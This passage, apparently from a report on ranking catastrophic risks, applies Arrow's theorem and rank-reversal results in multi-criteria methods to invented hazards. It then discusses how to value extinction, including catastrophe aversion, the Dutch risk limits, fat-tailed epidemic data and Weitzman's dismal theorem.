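In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes far beyond majority voting. Arrow was interested in how a society could combine its members' rankings of policies or candidates. The mathematics is the same if criteria replace people and risks replace candidates, and Arrow himself applied it to industrial decisions in a 1986 book with Hervé Raynaud. For a risk table, the conditions are:

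- The rule always produces a ranking without circles, whatever order each criterion puts the risks in.
- If one risk is worse than another on every criterion, it ranks as worse overall.
- The overall order of two risks depends only on how the criteria order those two.
- No single criterion always determines the overall order regardless of the rest.

With three or more risks, no rule that uses only the orders can meet all four conditions.

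Two criteria are enough to show why. Expected deaths give the order Q, R, S, and extinction gives R, S, Q. Suppose a rule ranks Q above R. R is worse than S on both criteria, so R must rank above S, and so must Q. But only expected deaths put Q above S. Since the order of Q and S must not depend on R, the rule has to follow expected deaths for Q and S whenever the two criteria disagree in this way. Similar steps extend the result to every pair, so expected deaths alone determine the ranking. If the rule ranks R above Q instead, extinction alone determines it. A tie between Q and R doesn't avoid the problem, because Q would still have to rank above S.

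This happens because the rule uses only the order of the risks on each criterion, not the size of each lead. R ranks above Q on extinction whether R's probability is 0.08% or 80%, so a large lead on one criterion can't outweigh a small lead on another.

Amartya Sen, another economist, found the best-known way out in 1970 by replacing the orders with numbers. As Okasha explains, the numbers must show how large the differences are within each criterion and also be comparable across criteria. In the risk table, F makes them comparable. Q leads R by 3.24 million expected deaths, and R leads Q by 0.08% of F, so anyone who has chosen a value for F can tell which lead is larger. Adding the two columns then meets all four conditions, if the third is restated to require that the order of two risks depend only on their own numbers.

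Multiplying the scores also satisfies Arrow's conditions, even without an exchange rate between criteria, if every criterion has a true zero and no negative values. Bayesian statisticians rank theories in a similar way, by multiplying a theory's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. But multiplying expected deaths by the probability of extinction also ties Q with P, so a rule can meet Arrow's conditions and still be a bad one.

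Labels can work too, if they mean the same thing on every criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives an example in which voters grade each candidate from "excellent" to "terrible" and the candidates are ranked by median grade. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes a common set of verdicts for scientific theories. But medians are a poor choice for catastrophes. A hazard that is "moderate" on six criteria and "catastrophic" on the seventh has a median of "moderate", so the "catastrophic" grade has no effect on its ranking.

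### Whether the theorem applies to criteria

The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that criteria differ from voters. People can change their minds, so a voting rule has to handle any set of preferences. A moral criterion ranks a given set of options in only one way, so a rule for weighing moral reasons doesn't have to work for every conceivable set of rankings, and Arrow's proof fails without that condition. Michael Morreau, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, has argued that the theorem doesn't apply to the choice between scientific theories either.

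Some related theorems need only one set of orders. They replace the third condition with a stricter one: if each criterion orders two pairs of risks the same way, the overall ranking must too. This condition is easy to reject when numbers are available. Q has more expected deaths than R or S and a lower probability of extinction than either, so the condition would put Q above both or below both. But if F is between 4.05 and 10 billion lives, Q belongs below R and above S, because R's higher probability of extinction outweighs Q's extra expected deaths and S's does not.

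Hurley's objection seems right for a single comparison with settled facts, but weaker for a national register. Officials reuse the same method across editions, and new evidence can change the order of the risks on any criterion, as it did when the UK government reassessed the failure of water infrastructure. A rule for a register therefore has to work for many possible orders, though probably not all of them.

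The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems. Okasha started from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's claim that scientists can weigh accuracy, simplicity and other virtues in many reasonable ways, and that there is no neutral procedure for choosing one. Arrow's theorem seems to imply the opposite problem, that no procedure is acceptable. Okasha concludes that richer information solves Arrow's problem but brings back Kuhn's problem of how to choose among many. The same is true of risk tables, because every positive value of F gives a weighted sum that meets the conditions, and Arrow's theorem doesn't help to choose among them.

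### How removing P reverses Q and R

A rank reversal happens when adding or removing one risk changes the order of two others. A plain weighted sum can produce one if the scales run from the mildest to the worst hazard in the table, as they often do. Here extinction has 30% of the weight in every column, and the last column uses scales that always run from 0 to 10 million expected deaths and from 0 to 0.1% for extinction:

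| Hazard | All four hazards | Without P | Fixed scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| R | 0.748 | 0.546 | 0.713 |
| S | 0.499 | 0.188 | 0.500 |
| P | 0 | not in the table | 0.070 |

With all four hazards, R scores 0.64 on expected deaths and 1 on extinction, for a total of 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.748. Q scores 1 and 0, for a total of 0.700. Removing P raises the mildest level of expected deaths from 1 million to 5 million. R is then about 35% of the way from the mildest level to the worst, and its total falls to 0.7 × 0.352 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.546. Q's total is still 0.700, so Q moves into first place.

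The 30% weight now implies an F of about 2.7 billion lives instead of 4.8 billion, and Q and R tie at 4.05 billion. This happens even though neither Q nor R has changed and P was the smallest hazard in the list.

With fixed endpoints, R's total is 0.713 and Q's is 0.700 whether or not P is included. A new hazard beyond the end of a scale scores more than 1. However, the weights have to refer to these fixed ranges.

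Removing a criterion can also change the ranking, even if all the hazards tie on that criterion. Suppose expected deaths and a tied criterion equally split a group weight of 60%, and extinction has the other 40%. Deleting the tied criterion and leaving the group weight at 60% raises the weight on expected deaths from 30% to 60%, which moves Q from below S to above it. Spreading the deleted criterion's weight across all the remaining criteria, in proportion to their current weights, would keep the old order.

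### The dispute over the Analytic Hierarchy Process

Most research on rank reversal concerns the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed. Of the 130 papers that Aires and Ferreira reviewed, 99 were about it. Users compare items two at a time and say how many times as important or preferable one is as the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. The answers form a square matrix *C*, and the method finds priorities *w* that satisfy:

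*Cw* = *λw*

where *λ* is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. If the answers are perfectly consistent, the priorities simply have the ratios that the user stated. In the original version, the priorities on each criterion add up to 1, and the method takes a weighted sum of them.

Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, showed that this can go wrong when a copy of the best option joins the list. The same thing can happen with the invented hazards. Suppose extinction has 20% of the weight. R has 30% of all expected deaths and 62% of the extinction probability, and its total score is 0.361, compared with 0.351 for Q. Now add a second hazard with the same figures as R. It takes an equal share of the extinction probability, so R's share drops from 62% to 38%. Q's share of expected deaths falls only from 44% to 34%. With the copy on the list, Q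 leads R by 0.271 to 0.259.

Belton and Gear proposed dividing each score by the highest one on that criterion instead of by the sum. Adding a copy doesn't change the highest score, so it can't reverse the order. Under this method, Q leads R by 0.80 to 0.74 with or without the copy.

The defenders replied that Belton and Gear's own method could reverse ranks too, and it can if the weights stay the same. Suppose we add a hazard, T, that has 40 million expected deaths and can't cause extinction. Q's score on expected deaths falls from 1 to 0.25, and R overtakes Q, 0.34 to 0.20. Belton and Gear answered that the weights should change when the highest score changes. If the weight on expected deaths rises from 80% to 94%, the trade-off is the same as before and Q ranks above R again.

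Saaty and Vargas (1984), in *The legitimacy of rank reversal*, went further and defended the reversals themselves, arguing that a new option can change the decision. *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker, 2009) gives an example. A woman slightly prefers hat A to hat B, then learns that the shop has another hat identical to A. She buys B because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat.

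Schoner (1991), in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, replies that if rarity matters, it should be a criterion. He also imagines someone who prefers tennis to golf and then discovers hiking, which they rate the same as tennis on enjoyment and health. AHP may now recommend golf, although the person would rather play tennis or hike.

Schoner accepts that a new option can reverse the ranking of existing ones when it brings information. A diner who doubts the cook orders steak instead of salmon, then hears that frogs' legs are available, decides that the cook must be good, and switches to salmon. If the frogs' legs run out, the diner still wants salmon, whereas an unjustified reversal disappears when the extra option is removed.

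For a list of hazards, the critics' argument is stronger. A second hazard like R doesn't make the first one less deadly, even if rarity may make a hat more attractive. If officials learn something about the first hazard from the second, they should change the first one's scores. Choosing projects is different because preventing one catastrophe can change the value of preventing another, but a model should represent that effect directly.

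In practice, the two sides have moved closer. AHP now has one mode that preserves ranks and one that doesn't, and Millet and Saaty give guidelines for choosing between them in *On the relativity of relative measures*. To preserve ranks, Saaty and colleagues recommend setting the top of each scale from the first set of options and letting later options score above 1, which is another way of fixing the endpoints.

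Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, calls the method's rankings arbitrary because users usually weight the criteria without looking at the options being compared. Schoner makes the same objection. Swing weighting avoids this problem by basing each criterion's weight on the range between the worst and best options on that criterion.

AHP can also reverse ranks when the list stays the same. For NASA's planned Gateway station near the Moon, astronauts compared 20 features in pairs, marking the more important one in each pair. Under the manual, each mark counted as a 2, meaning "twice as important". In *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, Mazurek and Calvo (2025) applied AHP to six of the features, and trash removal ranked above a room table. When they replaced the 2s with 6s, the table ranked higher, although the astronauts' judgements were the same.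 Using the geometric mean of each row of the matrix instead of the eigenvector avoids this, and the two features then tie at every value. Saaty and colleagues reject the geometric mean because they think it ignores indirect comparisons, such as what A against B and B against C imply about A against C.

### Reversals in outranking methods

Outranking methods can also reverse the order of two hazards when a third is removed. In the simplest version of PROMETHEE, with all four hazards and 30% of the weight on extinction, R's wins minus losses average 0.53 and Q's average 0.50. Without P, Q leads by 0.40 to 0.30. R beats P on both criteria, while Q only ties with P on extinction, so removing P lowers R's average more. Fixed endpoints can't prevent this reversal because the method compares hazards directly with each other and doesn't use endpoints.

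Such reversals can happen only when two options are close. Aires and Ferreira report that removing one option can't change the order of two others if one of the two has both higher average wins and lower average losses, each by more than 1/(*n* − 1). Here *n* is the number of options, and both averages are on a scale from 0 to 1. For the four hazards, that means leads of more than a third. In a register of 95 risks, leads of just over 0.01 would be enough.

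Aires and Ferreira describe a 2008 study in which Wang and Triantaphyllou tested ELECTRE on ten published cases. In six, replacing a losing option with a worse one changed the winner. In nine, the results broke transitivity, the principle that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Defenders of ELECTRE answered that this is a weakness only for people who insist that preferences must be transitive. That is a fair defence of a method for exploring a difficult choice, but a government that wants a list of priorities from first to last needs transitivity.

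Reversals may still be uncommon in ordinary use. In one large simulation, AHP disagreed with a method immune to rank reversal in only a small percentage of cases, and the disagreements were rarely large. In another, adding an option caused no reversals with weighted sums or products, some with AHP and the most with ELECTRE. Reversals became more frequent as the number of options grew. Aires and Ferreira advise caution about such comparisons between methods. The makers of a table can check their own ranking more directly by deleting each risk in turn and seeing whether the order of the others changes.

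## Deciding how much worse extinction is

Q has more expected deaths than R, but only R could kill everyone. Ranking them requires deciding how much worse it is for everyone to die than for nearly everyone to die. The extinction loss, F, expresses that difference as a number of lives. Anyone who leaves F out of a table has still made that decision, because the ranking is the same as if F were zero.

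### The break-even values of F

As the swing weights showed, the order of the four hazards changes at two values of F. R overtakes Q at 4.05 billion lives, where a 0.08% chance of losing F offsets Q's lead in expected deaths, and S overtakes Q at 10 billion.

The first figure, 4.05 billion, is only about half the present population. An official who thinks extinction is slightly more than one and a half times as bad as 8 billion deaths should therefore put R first. Published values of F run from zero to numbers with more than 50 digits, but the ranking of Q and R depends only on whether F is above or below 4.05 billion.

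Projects also have break-even values of F. Per $1 billion, the project against P described earlier averts 250,000 expected deaths. The project against S averts 200,000 and also lowers the chance of extinction by 0.002 percentage points, so it is the better buy once F exceeds 2.5 billion. R's project overtakes P's only at 22.8 billion, although R is the larger risk even at the lowest value of F.

### Parfit's comparison

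In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so nearly all of human history may still be to come.

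With 8 billion people, the first difference is 7.92 billion deaths, and the second is 80 million deaths plus F. The second is greater if F is above 7.84 billion. Anyone who agrees with Parfit, even narrowly, should therefore rank R above Q.

Baum and Barrett object that the comparison assumes the surviving 1% would recover. If the survivors never rebuilt civilisation, the loss might be comparable to extinction. This objection could also return Q to first place. Suppose Q's 500 million deaths had a 4% chance of leading to a permanent collapse about as bad as extinction, and the milder outcomes of R and S had no such chance. Q would then have a 0.08% chance (2% × 4%) of ending in such a collapse, which equals R's chance of an outcome that bad, and Q would rank first whatever the value of F. For anyone with a large F, the chance of recovery may matter more than the death toll, and there is very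 little evidence about it.

Parfit was right about most people. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a similar comparison to the public, with 80% of people dying in the smaller catastrophe. In that version, the second difference is greater if F is above 4.8 billion. These are the shares who thought it was, among participants who ranked extinction as the worst outcome and no catastrophe as the best:

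| What participants read | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| only the three outcomes | 23% | 19% |
| a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| a description of a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what comes later. When the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, the British figure rose to 47% and the US figure to 29%, though the US increase was not statistically significant. A government that asked its citizens about F could probably get a majority on either side by changing a paragraph of the question.

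### Counting future lives

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* gives the best-known argument for an enormous F. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each person lives about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. That is about 2.5 million times the break-even for R and Q. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. Bostrom calls the 10¹⁶ figure conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. The argument needs only a few premises, mainly that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it doesn't matter when someone lives.

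The main difficulty is that preventing one extinction doesn't guarantee that humanity will survive for a billion years. Suppose 10 billion people would be born each century, but humanity had a 20% chance of dying out each century. It could then expect about four more centuries and 40 billion more lives, not 10¹⁶. Someone who thinks the danger is very high therefore has fewer future lives to protect, unless they also expect the danger to pass. But 40 billion is still enough to put R and S above Q. F would fall below 10 billion only if the risk stayed above 50% per century forever.

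Discounting lowers F much faster. With 100 million births a year and no further risk of extinction, future lives add up to 10 billion at a discount rate of 1%, 5 billion at 2% and 3.3 billion at 3%. Q therefore ranks first at 3% and second at 2%. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) estimates the benefit of halving all non-natural catastrophic risks over the next century. It uses a discount rate of zero in its main model and tests other rates afterwards. It argues that the usual rates of 3% to 8% are far higher than the yearly risk of catastrophe, so they could make human survival look unimportant.

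F also depends on how good the future would be. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that focusing only on this makes sense only if the likely futures are either extremely good or nearly worthless. If many futures lie in between, improving humanity's future could matter as much as ensuring that humanity survives. In that case, a large F is a reason to rank R above Q, but not to ignore everything except survival.

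### People who would otherwise never exist

Many people reject the idea that failing to create a happy person is a loss. If a couple decide not to have a child, nobody has missed out on a life and could complain. On this view, morality is about making people's lives go well, not about creating more people. Extinction is terrible because it kills 8 billion people, but the people who would have come later have lost nothing, so F is zero and Q ranks first.

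The standard objection is that nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to create a child whose life would contain nothing but agony, even though that child would also never exist otherwise. If the child's suffering counts against creating them, it is hard to explain why a happy child's happiness doesn't count in favor of creating them. Defenders can answer that a miserable child exists and has a complaint, while a happy child who is never born has none. Other philosophers find this asymmetry suspicious, and the dispute is still open.

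De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) that even people who find this view more plausible should allow for being wrong. They suggest giving a possible future life, for example, 10% of the value of a present one. They think reducing extinction risk would still often be highly cost-effective because there could be so many future people. That is clearly true with 10¹⁶ future lives, but with the 40 billion from the pessimistic example, F comes to 4 billion, which leaves Q just ahead of R. Some philosophers also distrust this way of allowing for error, because the theory with the largest numbers tends to determine the result even if it seems unlikely to be true.

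Someone who places no value on possible people can still have a positive F. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases ethics in this area on a commitment to humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes justice, science, art and the lives of people's grandchildren. Extinction would end that project, whether or not it wronged anyone unborn. Adams's view doesn't include a figure for how many lives the project is worth, which is its main weakness for a risk table. But an official who holds this view need only ask whether ending the project is worse than another 4 billion deaths.

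### Concern for present people only

A narrower position counts only people alive today. For hazards some way off, it differs from the previous position because it also ignores people who will be born before the catastrophe and would die in it. The best case for it is political, since a government answers to living citizens and spends their money. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make the related argument that treating the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming loss "overshoots". It would justify extreme sacrifices now for minuscule reductions in risk, and no democratic government could keep such a policy going.

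As a moral view, however, it is odd. It gives no weight today to a baby who will be born next year, but equal weight once the baby is born, so the ranking of a distant hazard would change merely because time had passed. The view also implies that universal infertility would be bad only because of its effects on people already alive.

Living people can care about what happens after they die. Shulman and Thornley would include what citizens are willing to pay because they care about this, which they call altruistic willingness to pay. At $5 per American, it comes to $1.65 billion a year, which they think would pay for extensive refuges where a few survivors could wait out a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save hardly anyone alive today, so they are worth little if F is zero.

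*The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the US judge Richard Posner put a dollar value on extinction when assessing whether a particle collider was worth its risk. He valued each life at $50,000, which gave $300 trillion for everyone alive, and then doubled the total as a "crude adjustment" for future lives. That value per life is very low, but it cancels out when F is expressed in lives. Doubling sets F equal to the present population, which is 8 billion in the invented world.

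These are the totals for three of the hazards, in millions of lives. P's is always 1 million.

| Position | F | Q | R | S | Order, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| possible people don't count | 0 | 10 | 6.76 | 5 | Q, R, S, P |
| future births discounted at 3% | 3.3 billion | 10 | 9.4 | 6.7 | Q, R, S, P |
| Posner's doubling | 8 billion | 10 | 13.2 | 9 | R, Q, S, P |
| 20% risk in every century | 40 billion | 10 | 38.8 | 25 | R, S, Q, P |
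| Bostrom's conservative figure | 10¹⁶ | 10 | 8 million | 5 million | R, S, Q, P |

Opinion surveys aren't a reliable way to choose a row. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that about two thirds of people in the US and China thought extinction within a century would be bad. A few percent thought it would be good, which may mean that their F is negative. Americans ranked preventing it below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, but they thought it would have to be 30% before prevention became the top priority. In China the two figures were 15% and 40%.

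These thresholds don't seem to guide people's priorities, even though they look as if an analyst could convert them into a value of F. In one experiment, some participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the others, yet they gave extinction no more priority over issues such as healthcare than the others did.

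### Catastrophe aversion

Catastrophe aversion is another reason to rank R above Q, and it doesn't depend on future generations. It is the view that one disaster that kills many people is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many events. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines it as a preference for less spread in the number of deaths when the average stays the same. A catastrophe-averse government would rather have 100 certain deaths than a 1% chance of 10,000.

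A simple way to represent this is to count N deaths as Nᵃ. If *a* is 1, every death counts equally. If *a* is 1.2, a disaster that kills ten times as many people is about 16 times as bad. To score a hazard, the analyst multiplies each outcome's Nᵃ by its probability and adds the results. With F at zero, the totals in millions are:

| Hazard | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 22 |
| Q | 10 | 549 |
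| R | 6.76 | 625 |
| S | 5 | 455 |

The numbers in the last column have no natural unit, but R ranks highest on them. R overtakes Q when *a* is about 1.15, and S overtakes Q at about 1.27.

With *a* at 1.2, a war that kills 99% of people is still 98.8% as bad as one that kills everyone, so raising *a* gives no special importance to whether anyone survives and cannot replace F. People who care whether anyone survives should use F, while those who object to large death tolls as such should use *a*. A person can hold both views, but someone who raises *a* because extinction seems uniquely bad, and then adds F for the same reason, has counted one concern twice.

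Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness, as Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. Suppose a dangerous job will kill one worker and leave another unharmed. A manager can divide the danger equally, so that each has an independent 50% chance of dying. The average is one death either way, but the fairer arrangement has a 25% chance of killing both. If the manager judges the options only by the number of deaths, preferring equal risks means preferring a more variable death toll, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion. The conflict disappears if fairness is a separate criterion. The manager could then flip a coin to decide who takes the job, which gives both workers the same risk and ensures that exactly one dies.

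### Dutch limits on frequency and number of deaths

Some governments have written catastrophe aversion into regulation. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* explains the Dutch rules for hazardous sites such as chemical plants. One rule keeps homes and other vulnerable buildings out of places where a person who stayed there constantly would have more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of being killed. This doesn't prevent large accidents, because a small risk to each person can still be a risk of many people dying together. A second criterion therefore sets the highest acceptable chance per year of an accident with at least *n* deaths:

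10⁻³ ÷ *n*²

The limit is 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths and 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths. Each tenfold rise in deaths requires a hundredfold fall in probability, whereas a government that treated all deaths equally would require roughly a tenfold fall. The general formula is *C* ÷ *n*^α, where *n* is the number of deaths, *C* sets how strict the limit is, and α sets how much aversion to large accidents it reflects.

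The Dutch government developed this limit for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas, then applied it to all major hazardous sites. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, argues that a uniform limit is a mistake, because such limits are a tool for efficiency and should differ where the cost of reducing risk differs greatly. The first rule already covers each person's own risk, which is a matter of fairness. Jongejan also points out that the cost-benefit analyses behind Dutch flood defences give each death the same weight, however many people die at once, so the government gave extra weight to large accidents at chemical plants but not to large floods.

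The formula would also be useless for extinction. For 8 billion deaths, it allows an annual chance of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³. No safety analysis could show that a risk was that small, because the chance of a mistake in the analysis would be far larger.

It isn't clear that the public shares the attitude behind these limits. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies from psychology, behavioural economics and the decision sciences, and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. One possible reason is that the riskier option often includes a good chance that nobody dies, and people may prefer that to certain deaths. A government can still adopt *a* = 1.2 on principle, but it would struggle to defend that choice as what citizens want.

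### Large spending without a value for F

Shulman and Thornley argue that a government can justify spending far more on catastrophic risks even if F is zero. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war), they put the total risk at about 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

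They propose a package for the US government that includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation of the benefit has four steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least 5/9 of people, so the package cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
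2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

Americans alive today would receive about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if only their benefit is counted. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

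In the comments on *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, an online version of the paper, Ord argued that the benefits to the UK's own citizens would be about 25 times smaller than in the US, because the UK has a fifth of the population and values a life at about a fifth as much. Even a benefit-cost ratio of 20 in the US would then fall just below 1 for the UK if it paid for everything. Ord added that a package that barely passes a cost-benefit test on average probably contains parts that fail, and that officials tend to distrust large spending based on speculative estimates. Thornley answered that the main calculation was deliberately cautious and left out smaller catastrophes, and that countries could share the cost. A speculative estimate, if unbiased, is also as likely to be too low as too high.

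The risk reduction is the weakest number, because Shulman and Thornley offer only a plausibility argument for it. The cautious version requires the package to remove about 5% of the total risk, which seems modest for $400 billion. Their preferred figure of 0.5 percentage points means removing 27% of it, which is much harder to accept without evidence.

The argument also doesn't settle which risk should come first. Ord estimates a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century but only a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from one, so nuclear war resembles Q. AI and engineered pandemics are closer to R. Shulman and Thornley accept that a policy based on future generations would move money from nuclear war to AI and pandemics. They think this would reduce existential risk only slightly, because a cost-benefit policy would already have paid for the best measures against those two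 risks. That is a good answer if a government funds everything that passes the cost-benefit test, but a government that can afford only one more project still needs a value for F.

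## Choosing a rule when the tail dominates

Once a government has chosen a value for F, it can rank hazards by expected loss, but the ranking depends heavily on the tail, meaning the least likely and most severe outcomes. If F is 8 billion lives, about 97% of R's expected loss comes from an outcome with a 0.08% chance. Data about such outcomes are scarce, so the estimate may be badly wrong. Even if the estimate is correct, multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can lead to strange choices. Other rules handle the tail differently and rank the four hazards in different orders.

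### Why past averages are usually too low

Suppose 99 of every 100 outbreaks of a disease kill 10 people each and the other one kills 10,000. The true average is about 110 deaths. A record of 50 outbreaks has about a 60% chance of containing no large one, and its average is then only 10. If it contains one, the average is about 210. The average from such a record is therefore usually far too low and otherwise too high.

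A distribution has a heavy tail, or fat tail, when rare, large events account for much of the total. The standard example is a power law, in which the chance of more than *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^(−α). Events that are ten times deadlier are then 10^α times rarer. If α is 2, they are 100 times rarer, so they add a tenth as much to the average as the smaller events do. They add about three times as much if α is 0.5, because they are only about three times rarer. When α is 1 or less, the contributions don't shrink as events get larger, and the mean is infinite. Any actual record has a finite average, but that average keeps jumping as larger events occur.

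In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death alone caused about 39% of all the deaths. They fitted a curve to the epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths and estimated a tail exponent α of about 0.62 (1/α = 1.62). By this estimate, an epidemic ten times as deadly is only about four times as rare.

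The true mean can't be infinite, because an epidemic can't kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore rescaled death tolls so that the world population, 7.7 billion, maps to infinity while tolls of the size seen so far hardly change. They fitted the power law to the rescaled tolls, whose distribution they call the dual distribution, and then converted the result back. This gave a mean of 20.1 million deaths for the large epidemics, compared with 13.9 million in the record, and an overall mean of 7 million, compared with 4.9 million. Because the tail is so heavy, the mean depends on the population limit, and doubling the population would raise it by about 30%.

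Death tolls from disease plausibly have a heavy tail because infections multiply. An outbreak that doubles 20 times reaches a million people, and one that doubles 30 times reaches a billion. Taleb points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that growth rates can have a thin tail even when the resulting death tolls follow a power law. Falls from ladders don't multiply, so their past average is a good guide to next year's toll. Cirillo and Taleb consider it a serious error to compare such accidents with epidemics by their average tolls.

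It is less certain that the mean is infinite. That requires a value of at least 1, and the estimate of 1.62 is little more than one standard error (0.52) above this threshold. The estimate stayed above 1 when Cirillo and Taleb varied every toll by up to 20% or left out up to seven epidemics, but these checks don't remove the uncertainty from having only about 25 large epidemics to study.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a log-normal distribution to the same data. In a log-normal, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, and the mean is always finite. Simulated log-normal data showed the same patterns Cirillo and Taleb took as signs of an infinite mean. The power law fitted as well as the log-normal only for the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths. The estimate of α also kept rising as Corral left out more of the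 smaller epidemics, as it would with log-normal data.

This dispute matters less than it seems for a risk table, because both models put the true mean well above the average in the record. Corral's fitted log-normal has a mean of about 25 million deaths, or about 14 million if no epidemic can kill more than 7.7 billion people. Neither model is good evidence about extinction, since no epidemic in the data came close to causing it.

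The anthropic shadow guarantees that the record for R is misleading. A strike by R kills 845 million people on average, but the record can contain only strikes that killed 50 million.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that limited data can make the tail overwhelm an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The argument in Weitzman (2009), *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, goes roughly as follows:

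1. Let *C* be future consumption, with today's level as 1. An extra unit of future consumption is worth *C*^(−*η*), where *η* again expresses how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 2 and consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much as now. At a hundredth, it is worth 10,000 times as much.
2. The amount that society would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future is the average of this value over all possible futures, with an adjustment for time preference.
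3. Suppose that growth, the logarithm of *C*, follows a bell curve with a known mean *μ* and a known spread *s*. The amount is then finite. It equals exp(−*δ* − *ημ* + ½*η*²*s*²), where *δ* is the time preference rate.
4. But nobody knows *s*. People have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, and many values remain possible. Averaging over them produces a curve with a heavier tail, which falls only as a power of the size of the shock.
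5. Far out in the tail, the probability therefore falls as a power while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially. The rise wins however many observations there are, so the average is infinite.

Weitzman removes the infinity by setting a floor under consumption. The floor depends on *λ*, which represents how much society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. With *η* at 2, the floor is 1/(1 + *λ*), or about 1% of today's consumption if *λ* is 100 and 0.1% if it is 1,000. Weitzman proves that the amount in step 2 rises without limit as *λ* rises. Economists can choose another cut-off, but their answer may then depend on a number that nobody knows how to set. F causes much the same difficulty in a table of catastrophes.

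William Nordhaus, whose climate models Weitzman was partly criticising, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he distinguishes weak from strong tail dominance using a building code for earthquakes. Suppose planning for a once-in-100-years earthquake means keeping buildings 100 metres from a fault. If the required distance rises for rarer earthquakes but eventually levels off, the tail is only weakly dominant. If the distance grows without limit, to 200, 400, 1,000 metres and beyond, the tail is strongly dominant and there is no best policy.

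A heavy tail alone doesn't make expected welfare infinite. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the probability density of very low consumption *c* is proportional to *c*^*k*, and expected welfare is finite if *k* is greater than *η* − 2, where *η* measures aversion to low consumption. For example, expected welfare is finite when *η* is 2.5 and *k* is 1.5, but infinite when *η* is 3.5 and *k* is 1. An infinite result therefore requires a very heavy tail, a very strong aversion to low consumption, or some combination of the two.

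Nordhaus also rejects the assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. Under that assumption, a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of its hitting Earth were 10^(−1,000,000). Real societies accept tiny chances of ruin when preventing them costs too much. The theorem also leaves out policy. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would not affect which policy is best, however much they added to the expected loss. Nordhaus also examined past collapses in consumption and concluded that their tail was not heavy enough to produce an infinite loss.

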